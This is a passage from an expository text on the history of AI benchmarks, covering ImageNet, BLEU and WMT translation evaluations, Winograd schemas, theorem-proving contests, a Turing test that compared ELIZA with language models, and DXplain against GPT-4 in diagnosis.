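### From digits to ImageNet

Four benchmarks mark the main stages of labelling. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the other three.

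| Benchmark | Began | Categories | Size | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 10 | 70,000 images | Name a digit |
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | 101 | Usually 15–30 training images per category | Name an object |
| PASCAL VOC | 2005 | 20 (in 2012) | 21,738 images (in 2012) | Name objects and draw boxes around them |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1,000 | About 1.4 million images | Name an object, with up to five guesses |

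MNIST had little room for improvement from the start. The best methods misclassified 0.7% to 0.8% of the test digits in 1998 and about 0.2%, or roughly 20 of 10,000, by the mid-2010s.

PASCAL VOC was much harder. Its usual score for drawing boxes around objects is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rising as a program finds more objects and falling with false alarms. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) lists results on the contest's 2007 images. Methods that used hand-designed descriptions of image patches improved from 29.0 in 2010 to 41.7 in 2013. A neural network reached 58.5 in 2014. It had also learned from outside images, which the rules for the other methods did not allow, so the jump reflects both a better method and more data.

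The ImageNet contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted under English nouns. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. The winning errors were:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
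| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Russakovsky and colleagues report the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes those for 2015 and 2017. The whole series belongs to the machine-learning era. Even the winners of 2010 and 2011, which used hand-designed features, fitted their classifiers to data.

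The first three results come from slightly different tests, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. A better measure of what AlexNet added is its lead over the 2012 runner-up, which had an error rate of 26.2% on the same images. Analysts have since tried to convert this lead into years of earlier progress. The images and categories stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so the error rates for those two years, 16.4% and 6.7%, can be compared fairly.

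Accuracy varied widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014. This was 100% for 121 categories, including red foxes and stingrays, but only 59% for the hardest category. Hooks, water bottles and velvet were among the difficult categories.

### Where the human figure came from

People often compare these errors with a human error rate of about 5%, a figure that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. Untrained people did badly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers used two annotators who had practised.

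The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, then got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of this annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the correct category in the list.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that people sometimes call ResNet's 3.57% "super-human". It was clearly better than the first annotator's 5.1%, which has a sampling error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. But the test favoured a program that had seen hundreds of examples of every category. Difficulty telling similar categories apart, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors. Russakovsky and colleagues also took the 204 images that both annotators had labelled and counted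 an image as correct if either annotator got it right. On this measure the human error rate fell to 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%.

GoogLeNet and the first annotator made different kinds of mistakes. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, but none of the annotator's errors happened because an object was small or thin. Flaws in the test also caused some errors, since about 0.3% of the images had a wrong label and many showed several objects although only one label counted. These flaws mattered little when the winning error rate was 28%, but much more when it was 2%.

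### New images for an old test

As with Switchboard, researchers had tested on the same ImageNet images for years and might have fitted their programs to them. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set as similar as possible to the old one (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period. As in the original process, online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given object. The instructions ruled out drawings and paintings, including the kind of line drawings used in the blocks world.

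The researchers chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories and checked the labels themselves. They then ran both sets through programs from about a decade of research, this time counting only each program's first guess.

| Program | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (the best on the old images) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
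| Fisher vectors (a method from before neural networks took over) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, far more than chance could explain with 10,000 images, but the ranking hardly changed. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a program that scored one point higher on the old images tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old test, the later programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have lowered every score by a similar amount.

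They think the new images were simply harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they made two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that a larger share of workers had accepted. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test for one set and 2.1 points higher for the other. Although all the photographs had correct labels, the choice of images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks after AlexNet.

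However, worker agreement does not fully explain the drop. Workers accepted images in the main new set slightly more often than the original images (73% versus 71% of the time), so by this measure the new set should have been a little easier. The measure is rough because as few as ten workers may have judged an image.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test could lower every score but preserve the ranking. In their model, a program's chance of labelling an image correctly is Φ(*s* − τ), where *s* is the program's skill, τ is the image's difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If every image has difficulty 0, programs with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. The better program still leads, by 19 points instead of 15.

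In a long series of scores, the ranking of the programs is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. If the contest had switched to the new images one year without announcing it, the chart would have shown a sharp decline even though no program had become worse. Recht and colleagues equate the best program's drop in top-5 accuracy, from 96% to 90%, with about five years of progress, because the 2013 winner had scored 89%. But that winner was scored on the old images. On the new images, the best program's first-guess accuracy was 28 points higher than AlexNet's, a slightly larger lead than on the old ones.

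To join the records of two tests, researchers need to run some of the same programs on both. Rebuilding an old program can introduce errors. Recht and colleagues had to write their own version of Fisher vectors, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published result. Their experiment also compared only programs that label photographs, so we can't extend its stable ranking to ACRONYM.

### Vision tests in 2025 and 2026

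The ImageNet labelling contest ended in 2017, and vision testing has since moved towards answering questions about images. Eckersley and Nasser were already tracking such tests that year, including one made of questions online workers had asked about photographs. By 2025 leading general-purpose models accepted both images and text, and developers commonly tested them on charts, diagrams, documents and video. Unlike AlexNet, these models can accept a line drawing of blocks and a question about it without being rebuilt.

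Some current tests return to the older aims. VSI-Bench, released in December 2024, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. The questions cover, for example, how far apart two objects are, how large a room is or which way to turn to reach something. They test spatial reasoning, but a model can answer a question about a sofa and a stove without working out where everything else is, which Roberts's program had to do.

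Tests of three-dimensional structure also continued throughout the ImageNet years. Russakovsky and colleagues mention KITTI, a 2012 benchmark for self-driving cars, part of which compares programs' distance estimates with laser measurements. The closest match to the symbolic programs is probably the BOP Challenge, which researchers have run since 2017. Programs receive three-dimensional models of objects, including plain industrial parts, and must report each object's position and orientation in an image. This is essentially SCERPO's task with a fixed scoring rule, so both neural networks and programs that match images to hand-built models could enter.

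## What do language benchmarks show?

Machine translation is the best language task for comparing the two eras, because rule-based and learned systems entered the same evaluations. But most sentences have many good translations, so the results depend heavily on who or what does the scoring.

### The ALPAC report

In the early 1960s, the US government funded computer programs that translated Russian scientific texts by looking words up in a dictionary and applying hand-written rules. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed this work, and the psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment for the committee.

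In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) compared three human and three machine translations of a Soviet book on cybernetics. Eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility, from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). They then read a careful translation of each sentence and rated how much it added to what they had understood, as a measure of accuracy. The students knew that machines had produced some of the sentences, but not which ones.

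The human translations had average intelligibility ratings of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, compared with 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A rating of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Students also took about twice as long to read and rate the machine-translated sentences.

Ratings of individual sentences translated by humans and by programs overlapped more than the averages suggest. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. A human translator, working quickly, wrote "far from each machine is called an automatic machine", while a program produced "by far not every machine is called automatic machine". Carroll reports that a second group of raters, who could read Russian, gave the human version an average of 4.00 and the program's version 8.00. Only three people rated each version, so the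 example illustrates the overlap, but its scores are not reliable.

The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), also cited a test in which readers of raw machine translations of physics papers understood 29% less and read 21% more slowly than readers of human translations. The report concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. US funding for the field then collapsed. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, thinks Carroll's experiment had as much impact as the report.

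As in speech recognition, a move to harder tasks could hide progress. ALPAC printed the output of four translation programs from the mid-1960s beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM. The older sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", were easier to read, but the demonstrators had used simple or selected text, while the later programs translated an article on space biology.

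### How BLEU works

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers wanted a score that a computer could calculate. Carroll had seen in 1966 that such a score could make evaluation circular. If a computer could measure translation quality by, say, counting words, builders of translation systems could use the same count to produce translations.

In 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, which soon became the standard measure. It counts the word sequences that a machine's translation shares with one or more human translations, called references. For each length *n* from one to four words, *p*ₙ is the share of the machine's *n*-word sequences that also appear in a reference. A repeated sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

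BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

Here *c* is the length of the machine's translation and *r* is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a program could get a perfect score by translating only the few words it was sure of. BLEU scores range from 0 to 1, although many researchers multiply them by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the minister will not attend the meeting in Madrid on Friday". Two programs translate the sentence as follows:

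| | "the minister will now attend the meeting in Madrid on Friday" | "on Friday the minister will miss the meeting in Madrid" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 10 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 8 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The first translation gets the minister's plans backwards and scores 0.70. The second is correct but scores 0.38, because it uses "miss" for "not attend" and puts the day first. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a test set of a thousand or more sentences, where scoring errors like these partly cancel out unless one kind of program regularly uses different words from the reference.

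### Two cases where BLEU misjudged quality

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed that BLEU scores can fail to reflect serious errors in word order. They took a real machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks and cut it wherever two neighbouring words did not match a reference translation. The resulting eight pieces can be arranged in 40,320 ways without lowering the score, although most of these arrangements are nonsense.

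They then looked for real cases in which BLEU and human judges disagreed. The first came from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, in which two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and for fluency. The entry with the best human ratings came sixth on BLEU. In one sentence, the reference said that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference. The top-rated entry had "will not attend" and received 5 and 4 for adequacy. The entry ranked second on BLEU garbled the meaning and received 3 and 2, although it shared about as many word sequences with the reference.

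Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy and 0.2% of the variation in fluency. Without the misjudged entry, those figures rose to 87% and 74%. The percentages are rough because they rest on six or seven points, but the low figures were clearly due mostly to that one unusual entry. English speakers had produced it by choosing among the machine's alternative phrases and editing the result, without using the Arabic text. The other six entries all came from statistical systems of the same type.

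The second case directly compares the two eras' methods. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial translator built on hand-written rules, with two phrase-based statistical systems, which learn from existing translations how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another. The statistical systems learned from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and the test used French sentences from the same source.

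One statistical system had the full training data, 14 to 15 million words in each language. The researchers gave the other only 1/64 of that data to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. If BLEU treated both kinds of system alike, people should have found the weakened system and Systran about equally good. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

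### Systran at the first WMT evaluation

A larger comparison took place the same year at a workshop that became WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Systran competed with mostly statistical systems from 13 other groups (Koehn and Monz, 2006, *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*). One of the two test sets came from the European Parliament, like the statistical systems' training data. The other consisted of newspaper-style editorials, which the organisers added late and without warning.

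The table compares Systran with whichever statistical system had the highest BLEU score. The adequacy figures show how far each system scored above or below the average of the systems a judge saw for the same sentence. Their margins of error range from 0.07 to 0.20.

| Test | Systran, BLEU | Top statistical system, BLEU | Systran, adequacy | Same statistical system, adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
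| Parliament, French to English | 21.4 | 30.8 | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Parliament, German to English | 15.9 | 27.3 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Parliament, English to French | 25.1 | 31.9 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Parliament, English to German | 9.8 | 18.2 | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| Editorials, French to English | 19.4 | 22.0 | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Editorials, German to English | 15.6 | 18.9 | +0.30 | +0.22 |
| Editorials, English to French | 25.3 | 23.7 | +0.50 | −0.13 |
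| Editorials, English to German | 10.8 | 11.0 | +0.47 | +0.31 |

On parliamentary text, Systran had the lowest BLEU score in every language pair it entered. People also preferred the best statistical systems to Systran in three of the four pairs, consistent with the BLEU scores, but BLEU ranked the weaker systems badly. From French to English, a statistical system from Valencia beat Systran on BLEU, 24.1 to 21.4, but its human-rated adequacy was −0.76, by far the worst of any system. The same reversal happened in both German pairs.

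The statistical systems got much worse on the editorials, while Systran held up. The judges ranked it clearly first for translation into French and German, and among the leaders for translation into English. In 2006, learned systems were generally better on the kind of text they had trained on, but a rule-based system was as good or better on unfamiliar political writing. The judges were mostly competitors, but they could not rate their own institution's system and had no obvious reason to favour Systran.

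### Why a score can favour one kind of system

The training text explains part of BLEU's bias against Systran. A system trained on parliamentary proceedings learns their set phrases, which also appear in the reference translations. Systran might choose an equally good synonym and get no credit. Koehn and Monz suspect that BLEU is very sensitive to such jargon, but this can't be the whole explanation, because BLEU still underrated Systran on the French editorials.

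Statistical systems also had the advantage that Carroll had warned about, because their builders commonly adjusted the systems' internal weights to raise BLEU on practice sentences. Systran's builders had tuned it neither to BLEU nor to the parliamentary text. The phrase-based systems also assembled their output from short stretches of human translation, which suits BLEU because it counts matching short stretches.

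Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommend BLEU for following small changes to a single system, tuning its weights, and comparing systems that use similar methods. If two systems share their training data and method, any bias in BLEU affects both about equally and mostly cancels out. BLEU is also quick to compute, whereas the 2006 judgments took volunteers about 180 hours. With so few ratings, Koehn and Monz could separate only about half of the pairs of systems on adequacy, compared with three-quarters on BLEU. Separating more pairs is useful only if BLEU ranks them correctly, which it usually did within one family of systems.

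The rise in BLEU scores in the 2000s is fair evidence that statistical translation was improving, but poor evidence of how far it had moved ahead of rule-based translation.

### Matxin and the work of correcting a translation

A Basque study used a more practical measure, the amount of correction a translation needs. An editor changes as little as possible to make the machine's output correct and understandable. The score, called HTER, is the number of changes divided by the number of words in the corrected version. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a group of words.

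In *Evaluación de un sistema de traducción automática basado en reglas* (2009), Mayor, Alegria and colleagues compared Matxin, their rule-based Spanish-to-Basque translator, with Matrex, a system trained on 50,000 sentences from a consumer magazine. One test used text from that magazine, and the other used broadcast news. Lower HTER and higher BLEU scores are better.

| Test | Matxin, HTER | Matrex, HTER | Matxin, BLEU | Matrex, BLEU |
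|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40.4% | 71.9% | 9.30 | 9.02 |
| Magazine | 43.6% | 58.0% | 6.31 | 8.03 |

The editor made 215 changes to Matxin's news translations, producing a corrected text of 532 words and punctuation marks, and 368 changes to Matrex's, producing one of 512. The two systems' BLEU scores on news were almost equal. On the magazine, Matrex had the higher BLEU score, although its translations needed considerably more editing.

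The HTER results come from a single editor and 50 sentences per test, and the researchers had built one of the systems. The difference on news is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it doesn't show that rules were generally better than learning, because Matrex had little text to learn from and Basque has complicated word endings. Mayor and colleagues accept that a larger collection of translations might have improved Matrex. Unlike a ranking, HTER also shows that even the better system, Matxin, wasn't a practical way to prepare text for publication, because an editor had to make about four changes for every ten words.

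### From neural networks to language models

WMT continued to collect human judgments, so its results don't depend on BLEU. Neural networks overtook phrase-based systems there in the mid-2010s, and as in speech recognition, one kind of learned system replaced another. In 2016, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or joint best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered, among systems restricted to the official training data.

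In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's translations with human ones. When judging accuracy, these translators had no clear preference if they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations if they read whole articles. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as using two different names for the same organisation. Carroll had also shown his raters isolated sentences, in random order, so a modern system would probably look closer to human quality in his experiment than in a test with whole documents.

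Large language models, which can do many tasks besides translation, came next. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs. A winning group is the best entry and any others that the ratings cannot reliably separate from it.

The 2025 evaluation was harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 60 systems on news, social media, speech, fiction and other texts. For most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and won in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the winning group for only 6 of 15 language pairs.

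*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a presentation by one of the organisers, reports that dedicated neural translators such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below general-purpose large language models on every task.

The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the drop from 7 of 11 pairs to 6 of 15 doesn't measure a year's progress. For three kinds of text in 2025, the organisers used a program to pick documents it predicted would be difficult. Where the human translations lost, annotators preferred some machine's version to the particular translations the organisers had obtained, which doesn't show that machines had surpassed the best translators. The "human" error rate in speech recognition similarly depended on which transcribers a company hired. The systems also still had trouble with specialised terms, unusual input and grammatical gender.

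Automatic scores were misleading again in 2025, although the newer ones mostly relied on neural networks rather than counting word sequences. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the top systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that this could happen. Some systems generate many translations and use an automatic quality score to choose one. If the evaluation uses a similar score, those systems have an advantage that may not reflect better translation. Tuning to BLEU had caused the same problem twenty years earlier.

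Reference translations have changed too. According to WMT (2026), any references for the 2026 evaluation are machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. BLEU would probably favour systems whose wording resembles those translations, so it is even less suitable for comparing different kinds of system.

Rule-based translation has not quite disappeared. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an entry in the 2026 conference programme for Northern Sámi and English, which Flammie Pirinen built from existing dictionaries and rules. Such methods make most sense for languages with few translated texts to learn from, which was also the argument for Matxin.

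No common score exists for the programs of 1966 and those of 2025. One could partly compare them by translating Carroll's Russian sentences with a current model and asking new raters to score the results on his nine-point scale. The new raters would also need to score the old translations, since they may be stricter or more lenient than the Harvard students were.

### The Winograd schemas

Translation tests reward good output regardless of how a program produces it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to require common sense, as an alternative to the Turing test. In the Turing test, a program tries to pass as a person in conversation, and it can get by with evasive replies, as the simple 1960s program ELIZA often did.

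Levesque's questions, called Winograd schemas, come in pairs. The original example is from Terry Winograd, who built a well-known blocks-world program: "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The question is who "they" refers to. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councillors to the demonstrators. Both versions have the same grammar, so a program has to use something else, presumably knowledge about councils and protests. Levesque also wanted questions that a program could not answer just by checking which words often occur together.

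Symbolic researchers had spent decades trying to write down commonsense knowledge, but neither they nor anyone else did well at first on Winograd schemas, which test it. In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45%. Three years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% on a standard set of 273 schemas by further training RoBERTa, a neural language model, on tens of thousands of similar questions. People score somewhat above 90%.

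Some of the schemas were easier than Levesque intended. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 could be answered from word associations. This flaw can't explain the result, because even if RoBERTa got all 37 right that way, it must have answered about 89% of the others correctly. The extra training complicates the result more, because the model had practised the format, which a person doesn't need to do.

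In 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two of Levesque's original collaborators, declared the Winograd Schema Challenge defeated but said that machines still lacked general common sense. The result showed that a learned system could resolve the challenge's ambiguous pronouns without hand-written rules about the situations described. It also disproved the assumption that only a program with broad common sense could pass.

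### A question-answering contest that a logic program won

Both kinds of system also competed at answering factual questions. Starting in 1999, NIST ran a contest in which programs searched a large collection of news articles for short answers, such as a date or a person's name. In 2002 the test had 500 questions, and human assessors checked the answers.

The winner, from Language Computer Corporation, answered 415 questions correctly, or 83%. No other team's best entry reached 60%, and a mainly statistical system from IBM got fewer than a third right. The winning program translated the question and each candidate passage into logical formulas, then tried to prove that the passage answered the question, using facts about word meanings from a hand-built dictionary. Its builders reported that it would have answered 317 questions correctly without the prover, so explicit logic added 98 correct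 answers.

Comparing the program with and without the prover gives good evidence that a symbolic method helped on a demanding test, well after statistical methods had taken over speech recognition. The program's win doesn't show that logic was better than learning in general, because the program also had learned parts, including one that analysed sentences, and had taken years of engineering.

Researchers later tested neural networks on some of the same questions. In 2020 REALM, a system from Google, got 46.8% right on a set drawn from the contests of 1999 to 2002. This score and the earlier 83% don't show which system was better, because REALM searched Wikipedia instead of the news articles and its answers were checked differently. A program matched them to fixed patterns, so it might have rejected a correct answer that a human assessor would have accepted.

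## What happens when old and new programs take the same test?

Researchers can avoid mismatches like the one between REALM and the logic program by giving an old program and a new one the same unseen problems. This requires working code for the old program, an input format that both can read, equal computing resources, and a test that neither program's builders had in mind.

Researchers rarely manage all four. None of the old entrants in the comparisons below is an unmodified program from the symbolic era. Some are re-creations, some are later programs of the same kind, and one has been updated for forty years. The input format causes particular trouble because old programs usually can't read ordinary English, so a person has to translate the problems for them.

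### A frozen program in a theorem-proving contest

Automated theorem provers come closest to meeting the conditions. These programs take axioms and a conjecture, written in formal logic, and search for a proof. Many assume that the conjecture is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Provers have competed every year since 1996 in the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC).

Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, explains that the organisers enter an old prover, Prover9 1109a, as a reference system, which stays unchanged so that they can judge progress by comparing newer programs with it. This version dates from November 2009 and was on the list again in July 2026. Prover9's predecessor, Otter, first released in the late 1980s, had this role in earlier contests, although its version number changed.

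All the provers read the same file format and run on identical eight-core processors, with the same time limit of at least two minutes per problem. The problems come from a public library, TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), in a release that appears only after the contest has started. The organisers favour new problems until these make up half of the test or run out. They also remove comments, shuffle the formulas and reverse equations at random, so that no program benefits from the way someone wrote a problem.

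Vampire is the usual winner and won all eight divisions in 2025, according to TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*. The table shows its results beside those of the reference system. The 2002 figures come from a division with a different problem format.

| Year | Reference system | Solved | Winner | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Otter 3.2 | 60 of 175 (34%) | Vampire | 158 of 175 (90%) |
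| 2007 | Otter 3.3 | 138 of 300 (46%) | Vampire 9.0 | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| 2023 | Prover9 | 127 of 500 (25%) | Vampire 4.8 | 451 of 500 (90%) |
| 2024 | Prover9 | 131 of 500 (26%) | Vampire 4.9 | 471 of 500 (94%) |
| 2025 | Prover9 | 119 of 500 (24%) | Vampire 5.0 | 455 of 500 (91%) |

The organisers of the theorem-proving competition leave out problems that most current provers can solve, so the test gets harder as provers improve. As a result, the winner's scores alone seem to show no progress over two decades. Comparing the best provers with an older reference system on the same problems shows how much they have improved.

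In the 2025 TPTP results, Vampire solved 33 of the 43 problems that were new that year, and Prover9 solved eight. Vampire's lead on these problems was very large, though slightly smaller than on the whole test. The comparison therefore holds up fairly well, even though Vampire's builders can practise on the public library and the reference version of Prover9 has not changed since 2009.

The other objection is that Prover9 uses only one of the eight cores. Vampire usually spreads its search over several, and the rules limit elapsed time rather than total computation. But Vampire solved 183 problems without making real use of the extra cores, already more than Prover9's total of 119.

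Comparing results from different years is harder because the problems may differ in difficulty. In a simple model, each program has a skill *s*, each year's problems have a difficulty *d*, and a program's odds of solving a problem (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(*s* − *d*). The ratio of two programs' odds is e^(*s*₁ − *s*₂), which doesn't depend on the difficulty. This ratio should therefore stay the same from year to year if neither program changes.

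Vampire 4.9 and Prover9 fit this model well. Vampire 4.9 had 46 times Prover9's odds in 2024 and 44 times in 2025, when the organisers entered it again as the previous winner. But Vampire 4.8 does not fit. In TPTP's 2023 results, it solved 451 of 500 problems, which gave it 27 times Prover9's odds. In the 2024 results, the same version solved only 370 and the ratio fell to eight, while Prover9's score hardly changed. The new problems were evidently much harder for Vampire 4.8 but not for Prover9, unless a change in the time limit or the set-up caused the drop. One reference system is therefore not enough to link two tests, because a set of problems can be hard for one method and easy for another.

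Retesting the previous winner can also show that a year brought no progress. In 2025 the previous winner, Vampire 4.9, was not eligible for the trophy but solved 466 problems, 11 more than the new version that won.

CASC mostly compares symbolic systems with each other. Its results are good evidence that symbolic theorem proving kept improving long after most AI researchers had turned to learning, but they are little help in measuring the gap between the two eras. Some entrants may now combine symbolic methods with learning, though. In a log of the 2026 contest from TPTP (2026), one of Vampire's settings refers to a file called loop7.pt in a folder of models. Files with that ending usually hold neural networks, so Vampire's search is probably now guided in part by learning.

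### ELIZA and language models in the Turing test

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. The program looks for keywords in a message and fits the surrounding words into a template. If someone types "I am worried about my exam", it might reply "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it finds no keyword, it replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

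In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave the same test to a re-creation of ELIZA and three language models. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research subjects, played 1,023 games that counted. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

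| Program | Persona | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. If judges guessed at random, every program would score 50%, and a model could pass without imitating anyone. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA about three-quarters of the time, so they could clearly tell some programs from people. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person more than half the time.

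The near tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o is more puzzling. Each figure comes from about 130 games, so the true difference could be ten percentage points in either direction. GPT-4o, released in 2024, can translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects, while ELIZA can do none of these. They can still score about the same because the test measures whether a program can pass for a stranger in a short chat, which is a much narrower skill than general ability.

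The persona's effect supports the same conclusion. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without any change to the model's parameters, which means that much of the difference came from how the model presented itself. GPT-4o had no persona, so its 21% is a poor guide to how well it could have imitated a person. Jones and Bergen also chose the persona and the two main models after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so the 73% is the result of a deliberate search for a convincing combination.

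Judges tested knowledge or reasoning, which language models do best, in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the writing. Some took ignorance as a sign of being human, reasoning that an AI would have known the answer. A modern model may therefore have to hide what it knows, which ELIZA never has to do. ELIZA could also benefit when the real person was rude. One judge chose it for this reason, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

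The 50-point gap between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with a persona is a rare direct comparison across six decades, since both programs faced the same judges and rules. It shows great progress in imitating people in conversation. But GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, so a low score on this test is almost no evidence about a program's other abilities.

### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Diagnosis is a more useful task, and DXplain, an expert system from the 1980s, is still available to attempt it. It contains profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and ranks them by how well they explain a patient's findings. Massachusetts General Hospital developed the first version in 1984 and has updated the system ever since, according to the Mass General Brigham press release *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*. Unlike Prover9 1109a, which is a fixed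 version, DXplain therefore combines an old design with modern medical knowledge.

In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, as they stood in March 2024, on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers had also never used the cases to build DXplain. Each program listed 25 possible diagnoses and succeeded if the correct one was anywhere on the list.

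The language models read the original case descriptions, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Six doctors from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in the text, with three reading each case. Feldman and Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two doctors had marked, then translated them into DXplain's terms. They prepared one version of each case with all the findings and another with only those the doctors considered relevant.

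| | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 26 of 36 (72%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| DXplain, relevant findings only | 23 of 36 (64%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| GPT-4 | 23 of 36 (64%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 21 of 36 (58%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

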